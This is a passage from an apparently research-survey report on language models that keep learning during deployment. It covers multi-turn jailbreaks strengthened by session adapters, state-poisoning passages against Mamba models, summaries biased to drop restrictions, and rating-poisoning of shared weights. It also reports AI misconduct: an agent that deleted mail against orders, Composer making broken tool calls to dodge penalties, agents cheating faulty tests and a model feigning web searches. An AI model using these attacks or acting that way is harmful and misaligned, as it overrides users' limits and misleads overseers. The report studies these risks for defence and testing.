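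The two Qwen models complied in at least half of the series without any updates, so the conversation alone accounted for most of their compliance. Llama and Gemma resisted most of the series when frozen, but their best-of-ten rates more than doubled with updating on. A developer who tested Llama with updating off would have measured a rate of 20 per cent, but the released model would have reached 51 per cent with updating on.

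The judge's labels matched human labels on 192 of 200 answers drawn from both kinds of session. The other eight were harmless answers that the judge labeled harmful, so the rates in both columns may be slightly too high.

To test whether updating might have weakened the models regardless of the training text, as in the studies of erosion, Feng and colleagues let the models read and answer the original messages but trained the adapter on other text. The average best-of-ten rate was 48.25 per cent when that text was harmful but about another topic. With harmless text, whether or not it was on the same topic, the average was 43.5 per cent, almost exactly the frozen rate. Individual models differed from their frozen rates by up to 11 points in either direction. Most of the rise therefore depended on training with text that was both harmful and on the topic of the final request.

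The harmless text about other topics came from Alpaca, the dataset that weakened refusals in all of Cao and colleagues' main runs. The two results are compatible because a session adapter takes one training step per message, whereas Cao and colleagues trained for hundreds of steps, with several examples in each. A much longer session of ordinary messages could still weaken refusals, even though these short sessions did not.

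A standard approximation for small updates helps to explain why the topic matters. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of some answer with respect to the adapter, and Δφ_t the change made at turn t. Then

change in the answer's log-probability ≈ Δφ_1 · g + Δφ_2 · g + …

An update that points partly in the direction of g makes the answer more likely, and one that points away from g makes it less likely. Earlier work on this kind of training, which Feng and colleagues cite, found that learning to predict a question usually also makes a matching answer more likely. Text close in meaning to the final request should therefore make the model more likely to fulfil it, while unrelated text should have little effect.

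Updating did not strengthen every attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other kinds of series, both of which avoided openly harmful requests before the end. In one, the updating and frozen versions never differed by more than 2.5 points. In the other, updating lowered the single-answer rate from 35 to 23 per cent for Llama and from 40 to 30 per cent for Gemma. The averages of 13 and 22 points apply to one kind of attack, so an operator can't use them to estimate how updating affects attacks in general.

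### Separating the adapter from the conversation

The comparison with the frozen control mixes two effects. The altered parameters may directly make the model comply with the last request. They may also have changed its earlier replies, which stay in the conversation and make compliance more likely. To separate these effects on Qwen3 8B, Feng and colleagues took finished sessions, combined the conversation from one version with the adapter from the other, and had the model generate the final answer. They also gave it the final request without the earlier conversation.

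Each cell shows the attack success rate, in per cent, on single answers and then on the best of ten. The service used a slightly more selective update rule here, so one figure differs by one percentage point from the earlier table.

| Conversation | Adapter in its starting state | Adapter after the session |
|---|---|---|
| From the frozen session | 59 / 67 | 66 / 71 |
| From the updating session | 60 / 80 | 73 / 85 |
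| None | 1 / 5 | 8 / 35 |

When single answers were scored, the adapter alone added 7 points, the changed replies alone added 1, and the two together added 14. When the best of ten answers was scored, the adapter alone added 4 points and the changed replies alone added 13. Some of these differences come from only a few requests, so the exact split is uncertain, but both the adapter and the changed replies seem to contribute.

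The bottom row shows the effect of the parameter changes alone. Without the conversation in its input, the model fulfilled 5 of the 100 requests within ten tries before the session and 35 after it. Deleting the conversation would therefore not return the model to its tested state, so a service with a "clear chat" button would also have to reset the adapter. An investigator who replayed the last request from the transcript on the released model could also fail to get the answer the user got. The conversation still had a larger effect than the parameter changes, raising the single-answer rate from 1 to 59 per cent without any change to the adapter.

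The adapter had a narrow effect and did not remove the model's refusals in general. With no conversation, it raised the single-answer rate from 1 to 8 per cent on the request its own session had led up to, but only to 2.1 per cent on the other 99. A provider who checked the adapter against a standard list of harmful requests could therefore easily conclude that nothing had happened. A detector that relied on fixed reference answers missed every successful attack, but a screen on incoming messages flagged every series.

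### Text that erases a recurrent memory

A recurrent state can become unsafe without learning anything harmful, because new text can also remove what an earlier message put there. Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, updates its state h at each token by

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the vector for the current token, A_t sets how much of the old state survives, and B_t sets how the token enters. The layer computes both matrices from the token it is reading, so some tokens make it forget more than others. Applying the rule to L further tokens gives

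h_(t+L) = A_(t+L) ⋯ A_(t+1) h_t + (what the L tokens wrote)

Suppose each of these tokens shrinks the old state to a fraction ρ of its size or less. After L tokens, at most ρ^L of it remains. If ρ is 0.9, ten tokens leave up to 35 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, they leave at most 0.1 per cent. The old content also has to compete with the new. If m is the size of the largest contribution that one of these tokens can make, a run that ends in that token outweighs everything the state held before once

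L > ln(|h_t| / m) / (−ln ρ)

For a state ten times as large as m and a ρ of 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.3, so four tokens are enough. An attention layer could still access the earlier tokens, but a recurrent layer can't.

Mamba has separate decay factors for the numbers in its state, while Mamba-2 uses one factor for each head, a parallel unit with its own state. A single token that causes strong decay can therefore erase the whole state of a Mamba-2 head, but an attacker has to find tokens that do this in many heads at once.

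Much of this forgetting is normal, because a fixed-size memory cannot retain everything. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a token's influence in Mamba decays exponentially with distance. An attacker poisons a recurrent state by choosing text that makes the model forget sooner or more completely than ordinary text would.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measured how much damage short passages of this kind can do. Each test gave a model the abstract of a scientific paper, then one of seven such passages, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The researchers repeated this with 120 abstracts from papers published too recently to be in the models' training data. On their scale, 0 is no better than guessing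 and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Layers | No passage | Average over seven passages | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 2.8B | Recurrent | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Recurrent | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini | Mostly Mamba, some attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mamba-2 and attention | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Attention | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

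(Mamba-2 and Nemotron also got a reminder about the first abstract just before the questions.)

Mamba's average score fell by 62 per cent, but this figure exaggerates the loss because Mamba performed poorly to begin with. Without a passage, it answered about 62 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Five of the seven passages produced statistically significant losses of 5 to 8 percentage points each.

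The comparison with transformers doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but its score was so close to zero that it could hardly fall. SmolLM3 kept its perfect score, but it had instruction training, which Mamba lacked. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open Mamba model of that size with such training. They base their claim that the architecture is responsible on the mathematics and on measurements inside Mamba's layers.

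A larger set of passages suggests that Mamba was not simply following instructions to forget. A passage saying the earlier text had been deleted lowered its score by 7.5 points, but a near-identical passage saying the text had been kept still lowered it by 5.4.

The seven passages raised some of Mamba-2's scores and lowered others. When the researchers searched for passages suited to that model, 37 of the 95 they tried reduced its score to zero. Its clean score was only 0.12, so this drop was also small.

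Models that combine recurrent and attention layers matter more in practice, and they did better. Jamba kept its near-perfect score under all seven passages, probably because its attention layers could still read the abstract. Nemotron's score fell under only one of the seven. A different, machine-optimised input reduced Jamba's score to zero, but it also broke Pythia, which has no recurrent state, so overwriting that state cannot fully explain the effect.

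Jamba looked weaker in a test of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that a model reads for another purpose. Adding passages similar to the earlier ones raised the success score of the hidden instructions from 0.49 to 0.74. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.51 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute the difference to Jamba's recurrent layers. This explanation is uncertain, because one part of the combined passage, used alone, multiplied the score by about 1.46 in both Jamba and the larger Llama. The test shows that Jamba is easier to hijack with such text, but not that a damaged state is the reason.

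### When the forgotten text is a restriction

Losing the details of an abstract makes a model less useful, but losing an instruction can make it dangerous. Many limits on a model exist only in what it has read, such as which files are confidential, whose approval a payment needs, and what it must not delete. Safety training can't supply these limits because they differ from one user to the next, so a model that forgets one may do something harmful even if every refusal it learned in training still works. Le Mercier and colleagues list forgotten guardrails and access restrictions among the risks, but their experiments tested recall of facts and resistance to hidden instructions, not whether a model keeps to an earlier restriction.

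A lost restriction appears to have caused harm in an agent with a different kind of memory, its context window. When a conversation grows too long for that window, the software often replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting her mail and continued after she told it to stop. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this explanation to Yue.

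A controlled experiment supports her explanation. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents in situations where they could overstep their authority, varying only what they remembered. The agents never overstepped when they had the full context or a summary that kept the restrictions, but they did in 87 per cent of runs when the summary left the restrictions out.

Restrictions also seem easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions and found that summaries kept 81 per cent of them. But the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets what it is building can look at the unfinished product, but it can't learn from the product that it was supposed to ask before deleting a file. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an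 attack that causes this kind of loss deliberately, by biasing the summary so that it leaves out a legitimate restriction.

The problem is worse with a recurrent state than with a summary, because a user or monitor can read a summary and notice that a rule is missing but can't read a matrix that way. In a hybrid model, the attention layers may still hold the rule, as they apparently held Jamba's abstract. No one has yet measured how often hybrid models break an earlier restriction after reading text of this kind.

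### How realistic these attacks are

Hardly any public services have the parameter channel, where the measured effect is larger. A session adapter also limits the damage to one user's session. The attacker gets a harmful answer, which a patient person could often get from the frozen model.

Recurrent states are already in wide use, and someone other than the user can poison one. A model that summarises papers or screens job applications reads text by strangers, and some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. If such text poisons the state, the model loses the user's instructions, and the user is the victim. The same could happen with a session adapter if the service trained it on documents that users pasted in.

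Longer-lived updates would remove much of the protection that resets provide. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the startup Engram wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, and its founders imagine everyone having a model that is always training. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Engram had raised $98 million and had early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. If a whole team shares a model, text from one colleague, or from a document they opened, could affect the answers everyone else gets.

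In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested the case in which all users share the weights. They simulated a company that periodically retrains a 7-billion-parameter model on users' ratings of its answers. The attacker could only send prompts and rate the replies. The researchers measured the share of test questions on which the model preferred a false news claim to a true one. With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the training data, adding 1,000 ratings from the attacker raised this share from 27 to 85 per cent. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it still rose from 32 to 73 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60 per cent, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

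Those conditions favoured the attacker. Even in the larger mix, one person supplied 9 per cent of all ratings, far more than a single account would contribute to a popular service. The ordinary ratings came from a collection the model had already trained on, so they may have counteracted the attack less than fresh ones would. The questions also asked the model to choose between two statements, and a model that chooses a false claim in that format might not produce it unprompted.

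User feedback can put unwanted habits into the shared weights of a commercial product even when nobody attacks it, as happened with Cursor's coding model, Composer. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor changed the reward in both cases, and it tests each new version before release, so changes learned from one user's input are checked before they reach everyone else. A service that updates its weights during a conversation has no such check unless its designers add one.

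## Gradual change of dispositions over long interactions

Drift is a gradual change in a model's dispositions through many updates, each of which may be harmless on its own. A disposition is a tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as agreeing with customers or double-checking a calculation. Composer drifted when it learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions.

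Drift can overlap with erosion and poisoning. If a model slowly stops refusing harmful requests through ordinary use, that is both drift and erosion. A customer-service model that becomes a little more generous with refunds each week has drifted without eroding if it still refuses every harmful request. A patient attacker can cause the same slow change as ordinary customers, so an investigator may need to know who sent the inputs, and why, to tell drift from poisoning. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for models with fixed weights, separating shifts that another agent causes by trying to persuade the model from shifts that happen while the model reads material for a task.

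### When drift levels off

Many small changes add up to a large one only if they last. Let d be how far a disposition has moved from where testers found it, p the push it gets each turn, and λ the share of d that decays each turn:

d_(t+1) = (1 − λ) d_t + p

If each turn pushes a disposition by p and a fraction λ of it decays, the disposition levels off at d = p/λ, where the decay cancels the push. For example, with a push of 0.01 and decay of 1 per cent per turn, it levels off at 1. Without decay, it keeps growing with each turn.

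| Turns | 1 per cent decays each turn | Nothing decays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100 |

After 20 turns the two cases look almost the same, so a short test can't show whether drift has a limit. If each push of 0.01 is equally likely to go either way, the pushes mostly cancel, and after 1,000 turns the typical distance is about 0.3 without decay and 0.07 with it. Large drift therefore needs pushes that tend to go the same way, such as those from a reward that always favours longer conversations.

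Resetting a session adapter removes all of its drift at once, and a Gated DeltaNet layer decays old entries as it processes new tokens. Weights that all users share have no such reset or decay unless the developer adds one. Even when drift is limited, a disposition can settle at a harmful level.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found signs that drift levels off in models with fixed weights. Three open models played airline or shop customers, and the researchers measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for sticking to the customer's goal. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band instead of growing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level at which it settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6 when the researchers restated the goal twice during the conversation.

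The researchers inferred a restoring force because divergence tended to fall after it had been high. Noisy measurements produce the same pattern, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The conversations were also short, and the researchers did not measure changes in values, which they distinguish from losing track of a goal.

### Drift with fixed weights

A model's character can shift during a long chat without any weight updates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Researchers who want to show that weight updates cause drift therefore need to compare it with the drift that occurs when the weights are fixed.

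Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked such shifts inside three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity. They then subtracted the average activity for these characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis measures how closely its current activity resembles that of the ordinary assistant.

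The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with other models playing the users. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case study, Qwen3 32B came to encourage a simulated user's delusion that the two of them were discovering a new kind of mind.

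The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, though each message also reflected the conversation before it. After Qwen had taken on the role of an insider-trading broker, a series of ordinary requests for explanations returned it to its normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to hold the model in place. If h is the activity in a layer, v the axis and τ a chosen minimum, they replaced h with

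h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

This method raises the component along the axis to τ when it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When prompts assigned the model a harmful persona, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss on tests of ability. If the model's weights change, the axis itself might move, and a value of τ set on the released model might no longer fit.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found drift in coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues had found little. Lu and colleagues measured the model's activity while it answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted copies of real sessions with unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model that normally says it has no preferences might then answer "Python". On a scale of assistant-like behaviour from 0 to 3, 17 of 23 models scored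 at least 0.3 points lower in these sessions than after meaningless text of the same length.

The gap was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. In one session of 1,242 user turns, it averaged 0.72 points across 12 positions, and summarising the conversation did not remove it. A single short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. This looks more like a quick change of register than a slow change of character. Naming a favourite language is also harmless in itself.

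A control with frozen weights can separate this baseline from the effect of a session adapter's updates. In models with recurrent layers, however, the recurrent state may carry part of the persona.

### Agents that learn from experience

Some agents learn by writing notes. After each task, the agent saves a short summary of what it did to an external memory, and before a new task, the software adds the most relevant summaries to the prompt. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning this way makes agents less safe even when every task they learn from is harmless. Seven models with fixed weights collected experience on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful tasks.

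When the agents built a memory from a fixed set of tasks and then stopped adding to it, attack success rates rose for all seven models on all three test collections. The increases were 6 to 14 percentage points on browser tasks, 3 to 12 on household hazards and 2 to 7 on a larger set of web tests. The table shows the browser results for agents that kept adding to their memory. For the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with longer general instructions to check whether a longer prompt alone would have the same effect.

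| Model | Before, per cent | With experience | Longer prompt, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the notes therefore seems to matter, not just their length. But the control wasn't entirely neutral, because the longer instructions included extra clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful.

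Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the notes, which describe how to finish a task but almost never when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made GPT-4o less safe, although each note was harmless. But part of the increase in unsafe behaviour may reflect greater ability. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that changed from safe to unsafe, the notes had mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. In those cases, the agent may have been just as willing to do harm before but failed at it.

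The longest run, with Qwen3-32B, lasted more than 800 steps. The attack success rate rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent, roughly 20 more of the 657 test cases, and did not return to its starting level. A slow rise of this size in one model is weak evidence of what would happen over years. The design may also have limited the drift, because the agent read only three memory entries at a time, however large the memory grew.

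In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) include cases in which the weights did change, and call such unintended harmful change "misevolution". In one experiment, two 7-billion-parameter models set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions for 200 steps. In tests every ten steps, the share of safe answers to harmful requests gradually fell. At least one of the two was a base model without the usual safety training, so the result is weaker evidence of how well such training lasts. A separate computer-use agent refused harmful instructions at first, but carried them out after training on tasks built around its own failures.

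Memory alone produced a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent had collected strategies from software tasks for three rounds, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Instructing the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9 per cent.

Change could also be abrupt. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. The equation for steady pushes would not have predicted this sudden collapse.

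### From changed habits to changed values

A change in values affects what a model pursues across many situations, including ones unlike those it learned from, whereas an agent that hands out refunds has changed its behaviour in only one kind of situation. Some AI safety researchers argue that learning during deployment could change a model's values through rewards at work, reflection on its goals, or the spread of values through shared memory. Any one of these would be enough, so an objection to reflection, for example, would not refute the other two.

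#### Rewards at work

During training, developers choose the tasks and can remove those that teach bad habits. After deployment, a model that keeps learning may be rewarded for sales, ratings or time spent on a website. People paid by such measures sometimes become more manipulative, and the model might too.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. They tested two training methods on each model and measured five kinds of bad behaviour, such as misdescribing a product. Bad behaviour increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A large percentage increase can be a small absolute one. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Under the same method,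 disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

Rewards can also undo a trained habit without changing the weights. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use a coding tool on maths problems, which raised its tool use on hard problems from 45 to 57 per cent. They then gave it easy problems on which a correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it, and kept the results in its context. After five rounds, it used the tool on only 17 per cent of hard problems, and its accuracy on them had dropped from 59 to 45 per cent.

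Even if El and Zou's findings are correct, they may not show that the models' values changed, because all five measures come from the tasks the models trained on. A model that exaggerates in advertisements may be scrupulously honest when it summarises a medical report. Researchers could settle whether values changed by training one copy of a model on sales and another on the accuracy of its product descriptions, for the same length of time, and then comparing the two copies' honesty in unrelated work.

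#### Reflection on goals

An agent working on a long task has to judge whether its intermediate goals are worth pursuing, and it might come to question its deeper goals in the same way. It might then reinterpret several values as cases of one simpler principle, a process safety researchers call value systematisation. For example, a model trained to be honest, kind and fair could conclude that all three matter only because they reduce suffering, and then approve of a lie that reduces suffering. In an ordinary chat, that conclusion is lost when the chat ends, but an agent with lasting memory or weight updates could keep it and build on it.

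The best available evidence suggests that dispositions remain stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. The models could test each draft and decide when to stop. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing among the values stated in the prompts, and they were still there in a GPT-4o run extended to 101 versions. Both Claude models chose to stop in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine.

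This evidence is also limited, because Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The weights also stayed fixed, so each rewrite came from a model with its original training intact. That training may have pulled the prompts back each time, like the decay term in the equation. A model that wrote its conclusions into its weights would lose some of this stabilizing effect.

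An agent can also reason about how to reach a goal without reconsidering the goal, and developers can train for that. A stronger test would be to give agents months of work in which their values conflict, and delete the reflections of half of them. If reflection changes values, the two groups should make increasingly different choices in new conflicts.

#### Spread through shared memory

Agents that share a memory can pass on what they learn. This would give some dispositions an advantage, because an agent inclined to influence later agents would write more notes that change those agents than one inclined only to finish its task.

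*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed how quickly a behaviour can spread between agents with fixed weights. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When their shared record contained only honest work, 4 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 94 per cent when it showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

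Agents passed on the habit of cheating much less effectively than the method. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Han and colleagues found that, in a game where agents could collude, early successes led more of them to join in, while early failures discouraged them.

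Traits can also pass through training data that seems unrelated to them. In experiments on "subliminal learning", a model told to love wolves produces lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists starts to prefer wolves. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found this effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. With a rank-32 adapter, the second model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about its preferences when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent without a prompt. Before training, the figure was 9 per cent.

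That result is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests for services that update their models during use. These services usually have low-rank session adapters and the same system prompt every day, the conditions under which the effect appeared. A trait could spread from one user to another only if adapters were shared or merged. To test whether values spread, researchers could let groups of agents share notes or adapters for a long period, then give the shared material to fresh agents and measure their choices on tasks the material doesn't mention.

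### Learning that corrects faults

Persistent learning could also make a model's character more stable. A developer who notices the model making a mistake in a new situation could correct it the same day instead of waiting for the next model. An agent that remembers what it did last month can explain its actions better, provided it is honest. If its memory is text, people can also read it for signs of trouble.

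Some of the experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the rise in attack success by giving an agent's memory notes about refusing harmful tasks, though the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

Regular correction, including repeated character training, acts like extra decay in the equation. If it removes another 4 per cent of the departure each turn, a push of 0.01 produces a departure that levels off at 0.2 instead of 1. But correction works only for dispositions that someone measures, and only if they compare the model with the version that passed its tests. If they compare each version only with the previous one, small steps can add up unnoticed, as in the frog-boiling attack.

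## Testing the behaviour of a model that depends on its history

A tester first has to decide which updated model to compare with the version that passed its tests. A service that gives each of a million users a session adapter may be running a million different models at once, and each one changes again with its user's next message.

The tester therefore has to describe the whole collection. Let h be a history, meaning everything the system has read and written for one user so far, and let m(h) be what it has accumulated as a result. Users' histories follow some distribution H, and the pairs (θ, m(h)) that H produces form a distribution of effective parameters. Testers can set a pass mark, such as no harmful answer to any of 50 fixed requests, and then estimate

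q = the probability that the model (θ, m(h)) fails, for h drawn at random from H

At the start of a chat with an ordinary fixed model, the history h is empty for every user, so one test covers them all. If all users share weights that keep changing, there is still only one model at any moment, but its history is one of many that could have happened. In that case, q is the probability that the users' combined input leads to a failing model, and a single deployment shows only one outcome.

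### What a random sample of histories can show

Suppose testers draw 3,000 users' histories at random, test the model that each one produced, and find no failures. As with 3,000 prompts that reveal no failures in a fixed model, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that q is below about 0.1 per cent. Among a million users, up to about 1,000 models could still fail. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of histories tested, so lowering it to one user in a million would take three million histories without a failure, more than the service has users.

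Asking each model more questions does not make up for testing too few histories. Testers who put 100 requests to each of 30 models also ask 3,000 questions, but 30 clean histories show only that q is below 9.5 per cent. The upper limit on q also rises when tests can miss failing models. If a failing model answers one test request in a hundred harmfully, 50 requests will expose it only about 40 per cent of the time. Then 3,000 passes would be consistent with up to about 2,500 failing models in a million.

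The calculation also assumes that the sample came from the histories users produce in deployment. Suppose 2 per cent of users have histories of a kind the testers left out, such as sessions that last for weeks. Those users' models might all fail, so the limit rises from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent, or 21,000 users. Before release, a developer has no deployment histories and must use histories from an earlier model or invent them.

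Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each case came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that a model would respond harmfully to each prompt, even when p was tiny. They found that the highest p rises in a regular way with the number of prompts, with −ln p for the worst prompt shrinking by about the same factor for each tenfold increase.

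For example, suppose the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 6.1 for the worst of 10,000, which is a chance of about one in 460. For the worst of 100,000, the chance will be about one in 60.

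Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Testers could try the same method on histories by measuring the probability of a harmful answer after each one. But the forecasts assume that test and deployment cases come from the same distribution, and the experiments used fixed models. If a few histories damage a model badly and the rest barely affect it, testers may be unable to predict the severe cases from the mild ones.

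### Real histories and invented ones

As an agent builds up a memory over months, the notes it writes affect how it handles later tasks, and those tasks lead to more notes. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that testers could build an artificial memory as large as a real one but fail to reproduce this chain of cause and effect, or the pressures that determine which notes survive.

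*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* is mainly about unwanted values that spread through an agent's memory after release, a risk it calls speculative because no clear example exists. One respondent on the Alignment Forum expects selection among text memories to be weaker than reinforcement learning, so a model that came through training without power-seeking values would be unlikely to acquire them in use. The respondent adds that this is less reassuring if the developer worked hard to prevent such values during training but did nothing to prevent them afterwards.

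An experiment on a simpler kind of damage shows how much the chain can matter. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) had models with test-time training generate text and learn from it over streams of about 128,000 tokens. A control also read its own generated text but discarded the updates. At intervals, the researchers measured how well both versions predicted human-written passages.

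Keeping the updates made predictions worse at all three model sizes. At 125 million parameters, the extra loss was 3.01 nats, so the model typically gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have given. The extra loss was 6.00 nats at 760 million parameters and 0.40 nats at three billion.

The researchers then had a frozen copy write the text. The learning model still updated after every block, but its updates could no longer affect what it read next. In the two smaller models, this removed more than 98 per cent of the extra damage. A tester who used histories written by a frozen model would have missed nearly all of it. The experiment measured prediction, not safety. Its results apply most directly to systems that train on their own output. Feng and colleagues' chat service trained only on the user's messages, so the model's replies could affect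 its training only by changing what the user wrote next.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. It compared this method with a set of deliberately difficult prompts in 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7.

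The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web, and it did this 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted. OpenAI's researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. To use the method on an updating model, testers would have to run each whole conversation through the update rule before asking for a reply. Another model would still have written the earlier replies, so the test would only partly reproduce the real chain of cause and effect.

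### Testing a copy

A test can change a model that keeps learning, so testers have to run each test on a copy of a snapshot and then discard the copy. Luo and colleagues restored the weights and the attention memory after every measurement so that measuring could not alter the rest of the run. A matrix state has to update even while the model reads a test request, so each request needs a fresh copy. Otherwise, the answer to the second request will depend on the first.

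A discarded copy can't pass on what it learned from a test, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked it which came from tests. It labelled 99 to 100 per cent of transcripts from the usual test suites as tests, but only about 5 per cent of both real and simulated conversations. Test requests at the end of a real history should therefore be harder to spot, although a harmful request unrelated to the conversation might still stand out.

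### Five ways to test

| Protocol | What it can show | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen control | How much of a failure comes from updating | About twice the computation | Failures that both versions share; layers that can't work without updates |
| Tests after a standard set of updates | Whether those updates damage the model, in a form that allows comparison between models | Low | Other kinds of update |
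| Scheduled tests of deployed snapshots | How models with real histories behave | Repeated testing, stored copies and access to private conversations | Harm between tests |
| Search for worst-case histories | That a particular failure can happen | Many runs, usually repeated for each model | How common the failure is |
| Long simulated deployment | Slow changes that short tests miss | Very long runs with simulated users | Rare events, and differences between simulated and real users |

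#### Frozen controls

Failures can increase over time for reasons other than memory or updating. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations, such as disclosing confidential information, accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory. The emails had become more sensitive as the company approached its collapse.

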